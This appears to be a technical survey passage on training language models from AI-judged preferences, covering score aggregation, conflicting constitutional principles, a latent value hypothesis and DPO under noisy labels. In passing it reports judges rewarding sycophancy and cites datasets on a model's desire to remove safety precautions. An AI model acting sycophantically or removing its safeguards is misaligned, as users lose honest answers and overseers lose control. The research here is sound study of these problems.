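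The judge loses some information even earlier, when it reports its score as one whole number. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of deserving a 7 and a 40% chance of deserving an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.2. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss as a main reason a judge's scores can conflict with its own direct comparisons.

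Using only the judge's most likely score loses enough information to matter. On a nine-point scale, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the two responses' most likely scores tied in 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In those ties, comparing average scores still identified the better response about 70% of the time. Across all their settings, the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

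Some ties are real, and standard DPO has no way to represent them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that developers commonly throw such pairs away, and that adding them to ordinary DPO makes the student worse. Variants of DPO with a separate category for ties avoided this in translation and summarisation, and kept the student closer to the reference model. *TODO* (2024) describes one such variant, in which a response has to lead by some minimum amount $\alpha$ before it counts as preferred:

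$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \alpha\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two equally good responses, each wins with probability 38%, and the remaining 24% goes to a tie.

Letting the judge record a tie could be more useful for training values than for training skills. Two responses may be equally honest while one is warmer. If the judge has to pick a winner under a principle about honesty, it may well pick the warmer one, and the student model then learns warmth from a comparison meant to teach honesty. Recording a tie or discarding the pair would avoid this.

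### When two principles conflict

A judge also needs a way to decide when its principles conflict. Most of Bai and colleagues' 16 principles are instructions to choose the less harmful or more ethical response, but three also include warnings against sounding preachy, accusatory or condescending, and two cover only the response's manner.

Suppose a user wants to get out of a parking ticket by pretending their car broke down. Response A calls this dishonest and possibly illegal, and tells the user to take responsibility and pay. Response B cheerfully mentions that the council will probably want a garage receipt, then suggests checking whether the parking signs were obscured, which might be grounds for a genuine appeal.

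One of the 16 principles asks which response is less harmful, with close attention to whether it encourages illegal or unethical activity. That favours A, since B tells a would-be liar what evidence to produce. Another asks for the friendlier and more amiable response, which is clearly B. Say that a judge scores A and B at 5 and 3 for avoiding harm, and at 1 and 4 for friendliness. The label now depends on how the developer combines the two:

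| Rule for combining the principles | Chosen response |
|---|---|
| Draw one principle at random | A or B, with equal chances |
| Put harm first, and use friendliness only to break ties | A |
| Add the scores, each with weight 0.5 | B (3.5 against 3.0) |
| Add the scores, with weight 1 for harm and 0.5 for friendliness | A (5.5 against 5.0) |
| Take a majority vote that includes a third principle, on being respectful and cordial | B, by two votes to one |

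If the weighted sums are used as rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, the winner's lead of 0.5 gives it a soft label of 0.62. The winner is B in one case and A in the other, although the wording of the two principles and the judge's scores are the same in every row. Over thousands of similar pairs, one rule would train the student model to lecture people, and another would train it to help them politely with small frauds.

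The last row is realistic, because the third principle is also on Bai and colleagues' list and nearly repeats the second. Repeating a principle also gives it more weight when principles are drawn at random. A reward model trained on many similar pairs learns a compromise between the principles, and one that appears twice in slightly different words has about twice the influence. Bai and colleagues also used wording to change how models behaved. When overtrained models became harsh, or kept telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", they rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve.

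### How often does the combining rule matter?

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from existing labels to study how an AI judge chooses between two responses. They used language models to generate principles that would explain the preferences between model responses in three datasets, then applied the same principles to new pairs in several ways. In one, a model read the whole list of principles and picked a response. In another, a model applied each principle separately, either voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant, and a program counted the votes.

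The judge and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Using the most accurate relevant principle instead of the vote gave the same choice as the judge 71% of the time. The judge matched the original labels somewhat more often than the majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%). Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge was filling gaps in the list of principles with its own preferences. If so, part of its accuracy came from the model rather than the written principles.

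When the researchers discarded weak principles and rewrote vague ones, agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78%, and the two became nearly equal in accuracy.

Models also disagreed about individual principles, before any judgments were combined. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. One model applying the same principle twice agreed with itself 81% of the time. Changing the model therefore does affect how a principle is applied, but much of the disagreement comes from the inconsistency of a single model. A developer who changes the judge but keeps the same constitution should still expect different labels.

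These principles came from a model's guesses about why people preferred certain responses, and many concerned quality or style. A carefully written constitution might leave less room for interpretation, or it might leave more, since "ethical" is harder to apply than "concise". Clifford and colleagues recommend checking before training for pairs whose labels change with the combining rule or the judge. Such pairs show where the constitution is too vague, and people can then revise the principle or inspect the pair.

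### Giving each criterion a weight

A more direct remedy is to write the combining rule down. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, did this with the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to break the document into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and guidance for the judge. Separate criteria cover feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft, so that a developer can discourage both. The reward for a response is a weighted sum of its scores:

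$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The experiments used 89 criteria, mostly ones on which the candidate responses differed enough to be informative.

A judge cannot score some criteria, such as sycophancy, from the response alone. To score sycophancy, the judge obtained a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the assessment had changed. Neither Bai and colleagues' multiple-choice question nor LLM-jp-4's scoring prompt includes such a check.

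To set the initial weights, Gaebler and colleagues gave three models the full constitution and had each rank sets of responses. They then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two responses. The weights revealed a difference in how the models treated sycophancy that the rankings alone would have hidden. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings was positive, meaning that sycophancy raised a response's predicted rank. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

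The researchers then changed selected weights by hand, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and trained the models to imitate those responses with SFT. The main results were:

- Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, including on political topics that were absent from training. The full range was about as wide as the spread among existing commercial and open models.
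- Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful and also more harmful, on prompts where the two goals conflict. This gave the researchers a choice of compromises without collecting new preferences.
- Penalising sycophancy reduced how much a model's rating of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it. Some dependence remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because the judge's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

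The adjustments were largely, but not entirely, independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the weight on helpfulness moved some models to the political left, most noticeably Gemma.

Weighted criteria are easier to inspect than a judge's overall verdict, and a developer can correct a bad weight before training begins. But a model still has to do the scoring, and the developer has no direct control over behaviour that none of the criteria cover. Gaebler and colleagues trained only on the best of a fixed set of candidate responses. Flaws in the scores would matter more in reinforcement learning, because a student that keeps writing new responses can find ones that score well without being good. DPO on the best and worst candidates would avoid that risk, but the experiments did not test it.

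## Why can a model learn values from its own judgments?

When a strong model labels data for a weaker one, any improvement is fairly easy to explain, because the labeller has abilities that the weaker model lacks. It is harder to explain why a model improves when it labels its own responses. It receives no new facts or examples of good conduct, only a constitution, and Bai and colleagues' 16 short principles contain far too little text to teach a model what harm is.

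The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, makes this more puzzling. Under this theorem, processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. A model's labels are a processed form of what the model already contains, so they cannot give it new information about values. In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) asks why the model would write harmful responses if it could already tell them from harmless ones, and why its labels would be useful if it could not.

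The usual explanation is that judging and writing are separate abilities. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, says that self-improvement relies on good behaviour being easier to verify than to generate.

### Is checking easier than writing?

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much base models, which have had no post-training, gain from checking their own work. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and scored them, and the researchers discarded the low-scoring ones. The resulting rise in average quality is the generation-verification gap. It is positive if, for each question, the filter's choices correlate positively with the true quality of the answers.

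Medium and large models gained from this on mathematics problems, but the smallest gained nothing with nearly every checking method. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, yet Qwen-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters did not benefit. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that has never learned a fact can neither state nor check it.

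A model can partly know a fact, however. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the fact collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. Most of these tests gave the models candidate answers they had not generated, whereas Song's models had to catch their own mistakes, which is probably harder.

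If values work in a similar way, a pretrained model might recognise decent conduct well before it reliably produces it. Neither study tested this. Davidson and colleagues describe an "aesthetic" gap, like the one between appreciating Shakespeare and writing like him, which seems the closest match to values. They did not study it, partly because aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively.

### The latent value hypothesis

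Young proposes an explanation specific to values, called the latent value hypothesis. Pretraining text includes a great deal of moral discussion, from debates about ethics to content-moderation rules, and a model compresses it into its internal representations. The model uses little of this information when it writes, because it learned to predict all kinds of text, most of it unrelated to values. A constitution in the prompt makes the model use the information when it judges, and training on those judgments makes the information affect its ordinary writing.

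A geometric model makes the idea precise. Let $h$ be the list of numbers by which the network represents a response to a given prompt. Each response is then a point in a space with many dimensions. The inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far a response lies along a direction $v$. Young assumes that three directions matter:

- The **true value direction**, $v^*$, points towards better responses. A response's true safety is $S = \langle h, v^*\rangle + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the part that the representation does not capture.
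- The **generation direction**, $w$, describes what the model tends to write. The log-probability of a response is $\langle h, w\rangle$ plus a constant for the prompt.
- The **constitution direction**, $v_c$, describes what the model prefers when it judges under constitution $c$. It prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability $\sigma(\langle h_1, v_c\rangle - \langle h_2, v_c\rangle)$.

The formula for judgments is the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r = \langle h, v_c\rangle$. The best policy under DPO is proportional to the reference's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, so taking logarithms gives a sum:

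$$\log \pi^*(y) = \langle h, w\rangle + \frac{1}{\beta}\langle h, v_c\rangle + \text{const} = \Big\langle h,\; w + \frac{v_c}{\beta}\Big\rangle + \text{const}$$

So DPO moves the generation direction from $w$ to $w + v_c/\beta$.

Whether the move helps depends on how $v_c$ relates to $v^*$. For a small move, the average safety of the model's responses changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\langle \Sigma v_c,\, v^*\rangle$$

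where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $h$, which records how the model's responses vary. If they vary equally in every direction, the model improves exactly when $\langle v_c, v^*\rangle$ is positive. If they barely vary in the direction the constitution favours, there is little to choose between and training changes little.

This condition is weaker than the one in the paper's abstract, where RLAIF helps when $v_c$ matches true values better than $w$ does. The theorem needs only a positive correlation between $v_c$ and true values, because DPO adds $v_c$ to $w$ instead of replacing it. Within this model, even a mediocre judge improves the student if it meets this condition.

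Young uses a rough estimate to argue that judgment should be better than generation. If a small fraction $\eta$ of pretraining text concerns values, the generation direction, which is shaped by all of the text, should have an inner product with $v^*$ of only about $\eta$. For a constitution that refers to harm directly, the inner product should be close to 1, so the gap is about $1-\eta$.

### An example in two dimensions

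The paper's example uses representations with only two dimensions. Safety lies along the horizontal axis, so $v^* = (1, 0)$. The base model's generation direction is $(0.1, 0.995)$, almost at right angles to safety. A good constitution activates $(0.95, 0.31)$ and a harmful one activates $(-0.8, 0.6)$. With $\beta = 1$, DPO simply adds the constitution direction to the generation direction:

$$(0.1,\, 0.995) + (0.95,\, 0.31) = (1.05,\, 1.305)$$
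$$(0.1,\, 0.995) + (-0.8,\, 0.6) = (-0.7,\, 1.595)$$

Young then rescales each result to length 1 and takes its inner product with $v^*$, which gives the alignment figures below. The last column shows what these figures mean for behaviour, using two responses that differ only in safety, one at $(1, 0)$ and the other at $(-1, 0)$. It gives the probability that the model writes the safer one, given that it writes one of the two.

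| Model | Generation direction | Alignment with $v^*$ | Probability of the safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.10, 0.995) | 0.10 | 55% |
| After the good constitution | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 | 89% |
| After the harmful constitution | (−0.70, 1.595) | −0.40 | 20% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the constitution direction counts ten times as much. Alignment would then be 0.92 with the good constitution and −0.75 with the harmful one.

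A constitution can have a harmful effect without looking malicious. Young suggests that principles about being edgy, authentic or "not being preachy" might activate directions that run against safety. Young gives no evidence that they do, and Bai and colleagues' model became less harmful even though three of the principles used to train it discouraged preachiness. But those principles also included an instruction to prefer the less harmful response, and a constitution without this instruction might have had a different effect. The proof that harmful constitutions exist assumes that some prompt can activate a direction opposed to $v^*$. This is plausible, since pretraining text also includes forums where people endorse manipulation and violence.

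The model extends to several values. If the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are at an angle $\theta$, the directions that improve both form a wedge of $180° - \theta$. The wedge is 120° wide when $\theta$ is 60°, but only 30° wide when $\theta$ is 150°. If the two values are exactly opposed, no constitution can improve both. A wide angle would fit Gaebler and colleagues' finding that a higher weight on helpfulness also made models more harmful, although they chose prompts that bring the two values into conflict.

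### What an incomplete encoding costs

Even an ideal constitution can only draw on what the model's representations contain. Young measures how much they contain about safety with $\rho$, the correlation between true safety $S$ and the part of it that the representation encodes, $P = \langle h, v^*\rangle$. A value of 1 means the encoding is complete, and 0 means it contains nothing about safety.

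Suppose that a judge has to pick the safer of two random responses. Assume that $S$ and $P$ follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and that $S$ has standard deviation $\sigma_S$. The cost of judging by $P$ then takes four steps to work out:

1. A judge with access to $S$ picks the response with the higher $S$. The larger of two independent normal draws averages $\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is here the number 3.14.
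2. The model has access only to $P$, whose standard deviation is $\rho\,\sigma_S$. The $P$ of its pick therefore averages $\rho\,\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$.
3. The missing part $\epsilon$ is independent of $P$ and averages zero, so the true safety of the pick also averages $\rho\,\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$.
4. Subtracting gives the loss:

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

In the table, $\sigma_S = 1$. The last column gives the share of pairs that the model judges correctly, which is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ under the same assumptions.

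| $\rho$ | Average safety of the pick | Loss | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.564 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.508 | 0.056 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.339 | 0.226 | 70% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.564 | 50% |

Collecting more pairs does not reduce the loss, because every label comes from the same incomplete encoding. Young concludes that a larger labeller may help more than a larger dataset, and cites experiments in which larger labellers produced better students. Picking from more responses raises the loss and the benefit by the same factor. With the best of four, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, the 0.564 becomes 1.03 and the loss at $\rho = 0.6$ rises to 0.41.

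The formula applies to a single choice between two responses. Young says that standard arguments extend it to trained models, but does not spell them out or estimate $\rho$ for any real model. The constitution's wording may also impose a lower ceiling, because even a complete encoding is not enough if no constitution activates the right direction.

### Weak points in the argument

The estimated gap between judging and writing depends mostly on Young's assumption that a constitution activates nearly the right direction. The large gap follows almost immediately from that assumption. Young acknowledges that the model does not predict which direction a given text will activate. A developer can therefore use Young's model to explain a constitution's success afterwards, by inferring that $v_c$ must have been close to $v^*$, but not to choose between two drafts.

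Young's paper reports no new experiments. It relies partly on earlier work, which found that a single internal direction controls refusal in 13 chat models and that researchers can find this direction even in base models. Young takes this as a sign that pretraining creates a direction for harm, but a model's refusal may not reflect a judgment about harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a distinct direction for each. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction can lead it to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. These results undermine refusal as evidence, but they support the broader claims that models encode harm as a direction and that a model's behaviour can differ from its judgment.

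*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation. Deleting a tiny fraction of a model's parameters sharply reduced its ability to write harmful responses but left its ability to recognise and explain harm largely intact. However, this separation appeared mainly in models that had already had safety training, and the latent value hypothesis concerns what exists before that training.

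The linear model also fails for values that are best in moderation. More honesty may always be better, but a model can be too assertive. Suppose the best level of assertiveness is $\tau$ and safety falls with the squared distance from it. A constitution that favours assertiveness then improves a timid model but makes an overbearing one worse. Even when the average response is too timid, training pushes the responses that were already too assertive further from $\tau$.

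Young calls this a limitation, but it may come more from using a linear score than from self-labelling. An appendix to the paper replaces $\langle h, v_c\rangle$ with an arbitrary score $F_c(h)$ and finds that the model improves whenever this score correlates positively with true safety. A judge whose score peaks near $\tau$ would satisfy that condition. Gaebler and colleagues use separate criteria for feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft, which is a practical way to build such a score.

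### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same puzzle and suggests a different source of hidden knowledge. A model can easily compute how probable a given response is, but finding the most probable response can be intractable, and a model that writes one token at a time often misses it. "Sharpening" trains a model to favour responses with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. In the main version of the theory, the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response.

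To test this, the researchers sampled 50 responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the most probable one. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% relative to its usual output on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but by only 2% on school mathematics. Selecting by probability sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 did worse on school mathematics as the number of samples grew, because its most probable responses were short and skipped the reasoning.

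In the linear model, sharpening by probability differs from constitutional training. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, then $v_c$ is the same as $w$, and DPO turns $w$ into $(1 + 1/\beta)\,w$, which is longer but points in the same direction. In the two-dimensional example with $\beta = 1$, this would raise the probability of the safer response from 55% to only 60%. The good constitution raises it to 89% because it favours something other than what the model already tends to write.

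The latent value hypothesis is closer to sharpening than Young suggests. Young presents sharpening as an account of tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs and code, and the latent value hypothesis as its counterpart for values. But Huang and colleagues allow any self-reward and note that the score from a model prompted to act as a judge would qualify, which would seem to include a judge applying a constitution. They needed checkable answers in their experiments to confirm that responses with a high self-reward were actually good. Values have no checkable answers, so Young has to assume the equivalent, a positive correlation between $v_c$ and $v^*$.

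Huang and colleagues also prove that methods that rely on sampling need more samples as the model becomes less likely to write the response it would rate highest, a limit that does not appear in the linear model. If that probability is one in a thousand, a developer may need on the order of a thousand samples per prompt, although methods that deliberately explore unlikely responses can sometimes do better. Judging two responses is of little use when both are bad, so critique and revision may help by supplying a good response that the model would rarely write on its first attempt.

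### Moral judgments in base models

The latent value hypothesis requires pretrained models to contain usable moral judgments before any training on values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested this on four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B) using Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025).

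ICM labels a set of claims as true or false without human labels. It starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly adds or changes labels to find a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. One claim in the study was that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. If the model has labelled this claim false, it can more easily predict the same label for a similar claim about cancelling on a friend at the last minute.

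*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such a search can work. Labels to which a pretrained model assigns high joint probability have a short description under that model, and preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid fitting noise. On this account, the pretrained model is useful because it is the best available approximation of the process that produces such text, whether or not it contains a distinct direction for values.

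Alizadeh and colleagues compared the labels with human judgments on samples from two collections. On Norm Bank, which covers everyday norms, ICM was at least 81% accurate with every model. It did better than the chat versions of the same models and roughly matched or beat models fine-tuned on human labels. On ETHICS, which separates several moral frameworks, the gains were uneven. For the smaller Llama model, accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 65% with direct questions to 86% with ICM, and accuracy on duties and justice rose from about 58% to 80%. Accuracy on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant, rose only from 52% to 60%.

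ICM also reduced apparent social bias. The test used 8,094 statements that assign a human right to a particular group, such as women or refugees. The base models gave the wrong answer on 12.0% of them, the chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. Some of these errors may reflect facts rather than bias, since a model could answer that people in a certain country lack a right because their government withholds it. Rewording the statements to say that people "should have" the right lowered every model's error rate.

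Most of the study tests how models judge, not how they behave. The exception is an experiment that trained a reward model on ICM labels, then used that model to train an assistant. The reward model was 71% to 75% accurate, close to one trained on human labels. Yet the assistant won 71.7% of comparisons against an assistant trained with the human-label reward model. Such a large advantage is hard to attribute to better moral labels when the reward models were similarly accurate, so the comparison may have picked up other differences between the assistants.

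The human judgments used as the standard also come from a narrow sample of people. ETHICS relied on English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, so agreement with it shows that a model can reproduce those workers' views. The dataset has been public since 2020, and some of its labels may have been in the models' pretraining data.

The results only partly support Young. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the smaller Llama base model directly about the Norm Bank claims, with a prompt optimised to make it act like an assistant, it did barely better than guessing. The ICM search recovered labels from the same model that were at least 81% accurate, so the model contained much of the relevant information, but a direct question failed to elicit it. A judge prompted with a constitution also answers a direct question, so $v_c$ may be much further from $v^*$ than Young assumes,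 at least in small base models. Bai and colleagues placed solved examples before each question, which may have brought their judge closer to $v^*$.

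## What do random labelling errors do to the trained model?

A judge can know a good deal about values and still mislabel some pairs. The simplest errors to analyse are random flips, where the worse response gets the "chosen" label by chance. (A judge that consistently favours some feature, such as length, does a different kind of damage.)

Estimates of the labelling error rate vary widely. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant form of DPO, cites studies that found 20% to 40% of labels to be wrong or ambiguous, whether people or language models did the labelling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

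Agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of the flip rate, the fraction $e$ of pairs that a labeller gets wrong. If two labellers each err at random at this rate, they agree on $(1-e)^2 + e^2$ of the pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports that people agree on about 63% of pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 24%. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, a judge that applied the same principle twice agreed with itself 81% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 11%. The calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, even when a pair has no right answer, and it misses any mistake that both labellers share.

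AI labels can be far worse than this on value data. Galatolo and Beloucif had five open models label pairs from public datasets. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, matched 90% of the labels in a dataset called Nectar but only 47% in HH-RLHF, which is no better than chance. Errors in the original HH-RLHF labels cannot fully explain the low match, since a perfect judge would still have matched about three quarters of them.

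### The shrunken margin

Suppose that a careful labeller would prefer response 1 with probability $p$, and that chance then flips a fraction $e$ of the labels. Response 1 ends up with the "chosen" label in two ways: it wins and the label survives, or it loses and the label flips. The observed rate is therefore

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $e = 0.2$, $q$ is 0.77. The ideal margin is the log-odds of this rate, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, as with a soft label, so it falls from 2.94 without labelling errors to 1.21 with them. The table gives the ideal margin for a blatant case, a clear one and a close one.

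| Flip rate | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.95$ | $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 1.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If fewer than half the labels flip, the margin keeps its sign, so the student still learns to prefer the better response, but less strongly. Noise also removes most of the difference in margin between blatant and clear cases. At a flip rate of 0.2, no pair can have an ideal margin above $\log 4 = 1.39$, however obvious the right answer is.

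At this limit, the right and wrong labels cancel out. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin in the labelled direction. Suppose four copies of the wifi pair favour the refusal and one favours the hacking answer. With $m$ measured towards the refusal, the four have a total weight of $4\,\sigma(-m)$ and the one has a weight of $\sigma(m)$ in the opposite direction. These weights are equal at $m = 1.39$.

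### When the majority cannot outvote the error

The calculation assumes that the student is trained on many labels for each pair, or for pairs it treats as equivalent, but preference datasets usually contain one label per pair. A single hard label sets no target margin, so a student with enough capacity can learn the specific features of a mislabelled pair and keep widening its margin in the wrong direction. It might refuse to help with hacking in general but comply with requests that resemble a single mislabelled example.

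DPO's weighting makes this more likely. Once the student has learned from other pairs to favour refusals by a margin of 3, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.047 and a flipped one has 0.953, about twenty times as much. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a reason that DPO overfits, since badly misranked pairs get the most weight and are often mislabelled.

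Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out when the correct labels should outweigh the flipped ones. Their theory covers training that stops before the loss has fallen far, which developers often do to avoid overfitting. It assumes that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters with opposite correct answers. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model ranks almost all new pairs correctly even at flip rates $e$ approaching one half, provided there is enough data. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$. Close to $e = 0.5$, the model's error rate on new pairs rises roughly linearly towards 50%.

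They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic datasets about model behaviour, which contain few labelling errors. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, in five-point steps, and averaged ten runs at each setting. One dataset concerned a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate, and the other a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's representations separated the two sides much more clearly in the first dataset (a distance of 18.3, against 5.1), and accuracy on it withstood higher flip rates. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both datasets better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated less. DPO and two alternative losses showed the same pattern.

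These results suggest that a developer should check how well the student separates the two sides of a value before training on noisy labels for it. But the experiments measured only whether the student ranked new pairs correctly, and a student that does so may still not write good responses. Every pair in a dataset also taught the same value, which makes it easy for correct labels to outweigh wrong ones, whereas a dataset of the same size that covers fifty values has far fewer pairs for each.

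### Smoothing the labels

The oldest remedy is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023 as conservative DPO. It gives every pair the same soft label, $1-e$. This sets a target margin, so the student does not keep widening the margin on a wrongly labelled pair without limit.

However, smoothing shrinks the margin further rather than undoing the shrinkage from noise. In the example with $p = 0.95$, flips reduce the observed rate to 0.77, and smoothing at 0.2 turns that into $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.77 = 0.66$. The ideal margin falls from 2.94 to 1.21 with flips, then to 0.67 with smoothing.

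Galatolo and Beloucif found that label smoothing clearly helped when labels were very noisy. They trained a simple classifier on 500 human-labelled pairs, used it to label about 50,000 more, and ran DPO on those pairs. For their smallest model, the classifier disagreed with the original HH-RLHF labels on about 42% of pairs. The model trained on the classifier's labels matched or beat one trained on the original labels in 37% of comparisons without smoothing, and in 67% with smoothing of 0.4. Most of the improvement came from ties, though, and the model still lost more often than it won. The studies described below found that smoothing did about as well as plain DPO, or worse.

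### Subtracting the expected error

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, sought a loss that would equal the clean loss on average, in spite of the flips. Let $L$ be the DPO loss for the true label and $L'$ the loss for the opposite label. Suppose the new loss gives weight $a$ to the label in the dataset and weight $b$ to its opposite. A fraction $1-e$ of labels are right and contribute $aL + bL'$, while the rest contribute $aL' + bL$. For the average to equal $L$, the weights must satisfy

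$$(1-e)\,a + e\,b = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e\,a + (1-e)\,b = 0$$

which gives

$$a = \frac{1-e}{1-2e}, \qquad b = \frac{-e}{1-2e}$$

At $e = 0.2$ the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. For the wifi pair at a margin of 0.5, $L = 0.474$ and $L' = 0.974$, so the corrected loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.14 if it is wrong. The label is right with probability 0.8 and wrong with probability 0.2, so the average corrected loss is 0.474, equal to the clean loss.

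At $e = 0.4$ the weights are 3 and −2. The average is still 0.474, but the individual values are now −0.53 and 1.97, three times as far apart. Each pair therefore gives a much noisier estimate of the true loss, so the student needs more pairs to average out the difference. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 at 0.4. At 0.5 the weights become infinite, because the labels contain no information.

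The correction also depends on knowing $e$. With an assumed rate $\hat e$, it aims for the preference

$$\hat p = \frac{q - \hat e}{1 - 2\hat e}$$

Suppose the observed preference rate is 0.77 and the true flip rate is 0.2. Assuming a flip rate of 0.1 gives a preference of 0.84 and a margin of 1.64, so some of the shrinkage remains. Assuming 0.2 recovers the correct preference of 0.95 and margin of 2.94. Assuming 0.25, a modest overestimate, gives 1.04, which is not a probability. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, which is the problem smoothing was meant to prevent. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate on held-out data, but held-out labels normally contain the same errors.

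Their main experiment avoided this problem because they had introduced the noise themselves. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels. With the flipped labels, plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99. The task was unusually easy, since the researchers used a separate model to define the right answer and had first removed every pair whose scores differed by 0.1 or less.

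### Correcting the prediction instead

Wang and colleagues adjust the student's prediction rather than the label. If the student gives the labelled winner a probability of $\sigma(m)$, a labeller who flips a fraction $e$ of labels should produce that label with probability $(1-e)\,\sigma(m) + e\,\sigma(-m)$. Their unbiased DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, apart from a constant. The next table shows how strongly one pair affects the student under each loss when $e = 0.2$.

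| Student's margin for the labelled winner | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Ray Chowdhury's correction | Unbiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (student agrees) | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −3 (student disagrees) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |

Ray Chowdhury's correction adds the same amount to every pair's weight, so the pairs most likely to be mislabelled still get the largest weights, and the correctly labelled majority has to outweigh them. Unbiased DPO gives little weight to a pair once the student strongly prefers the response labelled as worse. This makes the student less likely to memorise a wrong label, but a correct label that contradicts the student's existing preferences also has little effect.

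Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped some of the labels, which were already somewhat noisy. GPT-5 compared each trained model with the model it started from. The table gives each method's win rate in percent at its best setting.

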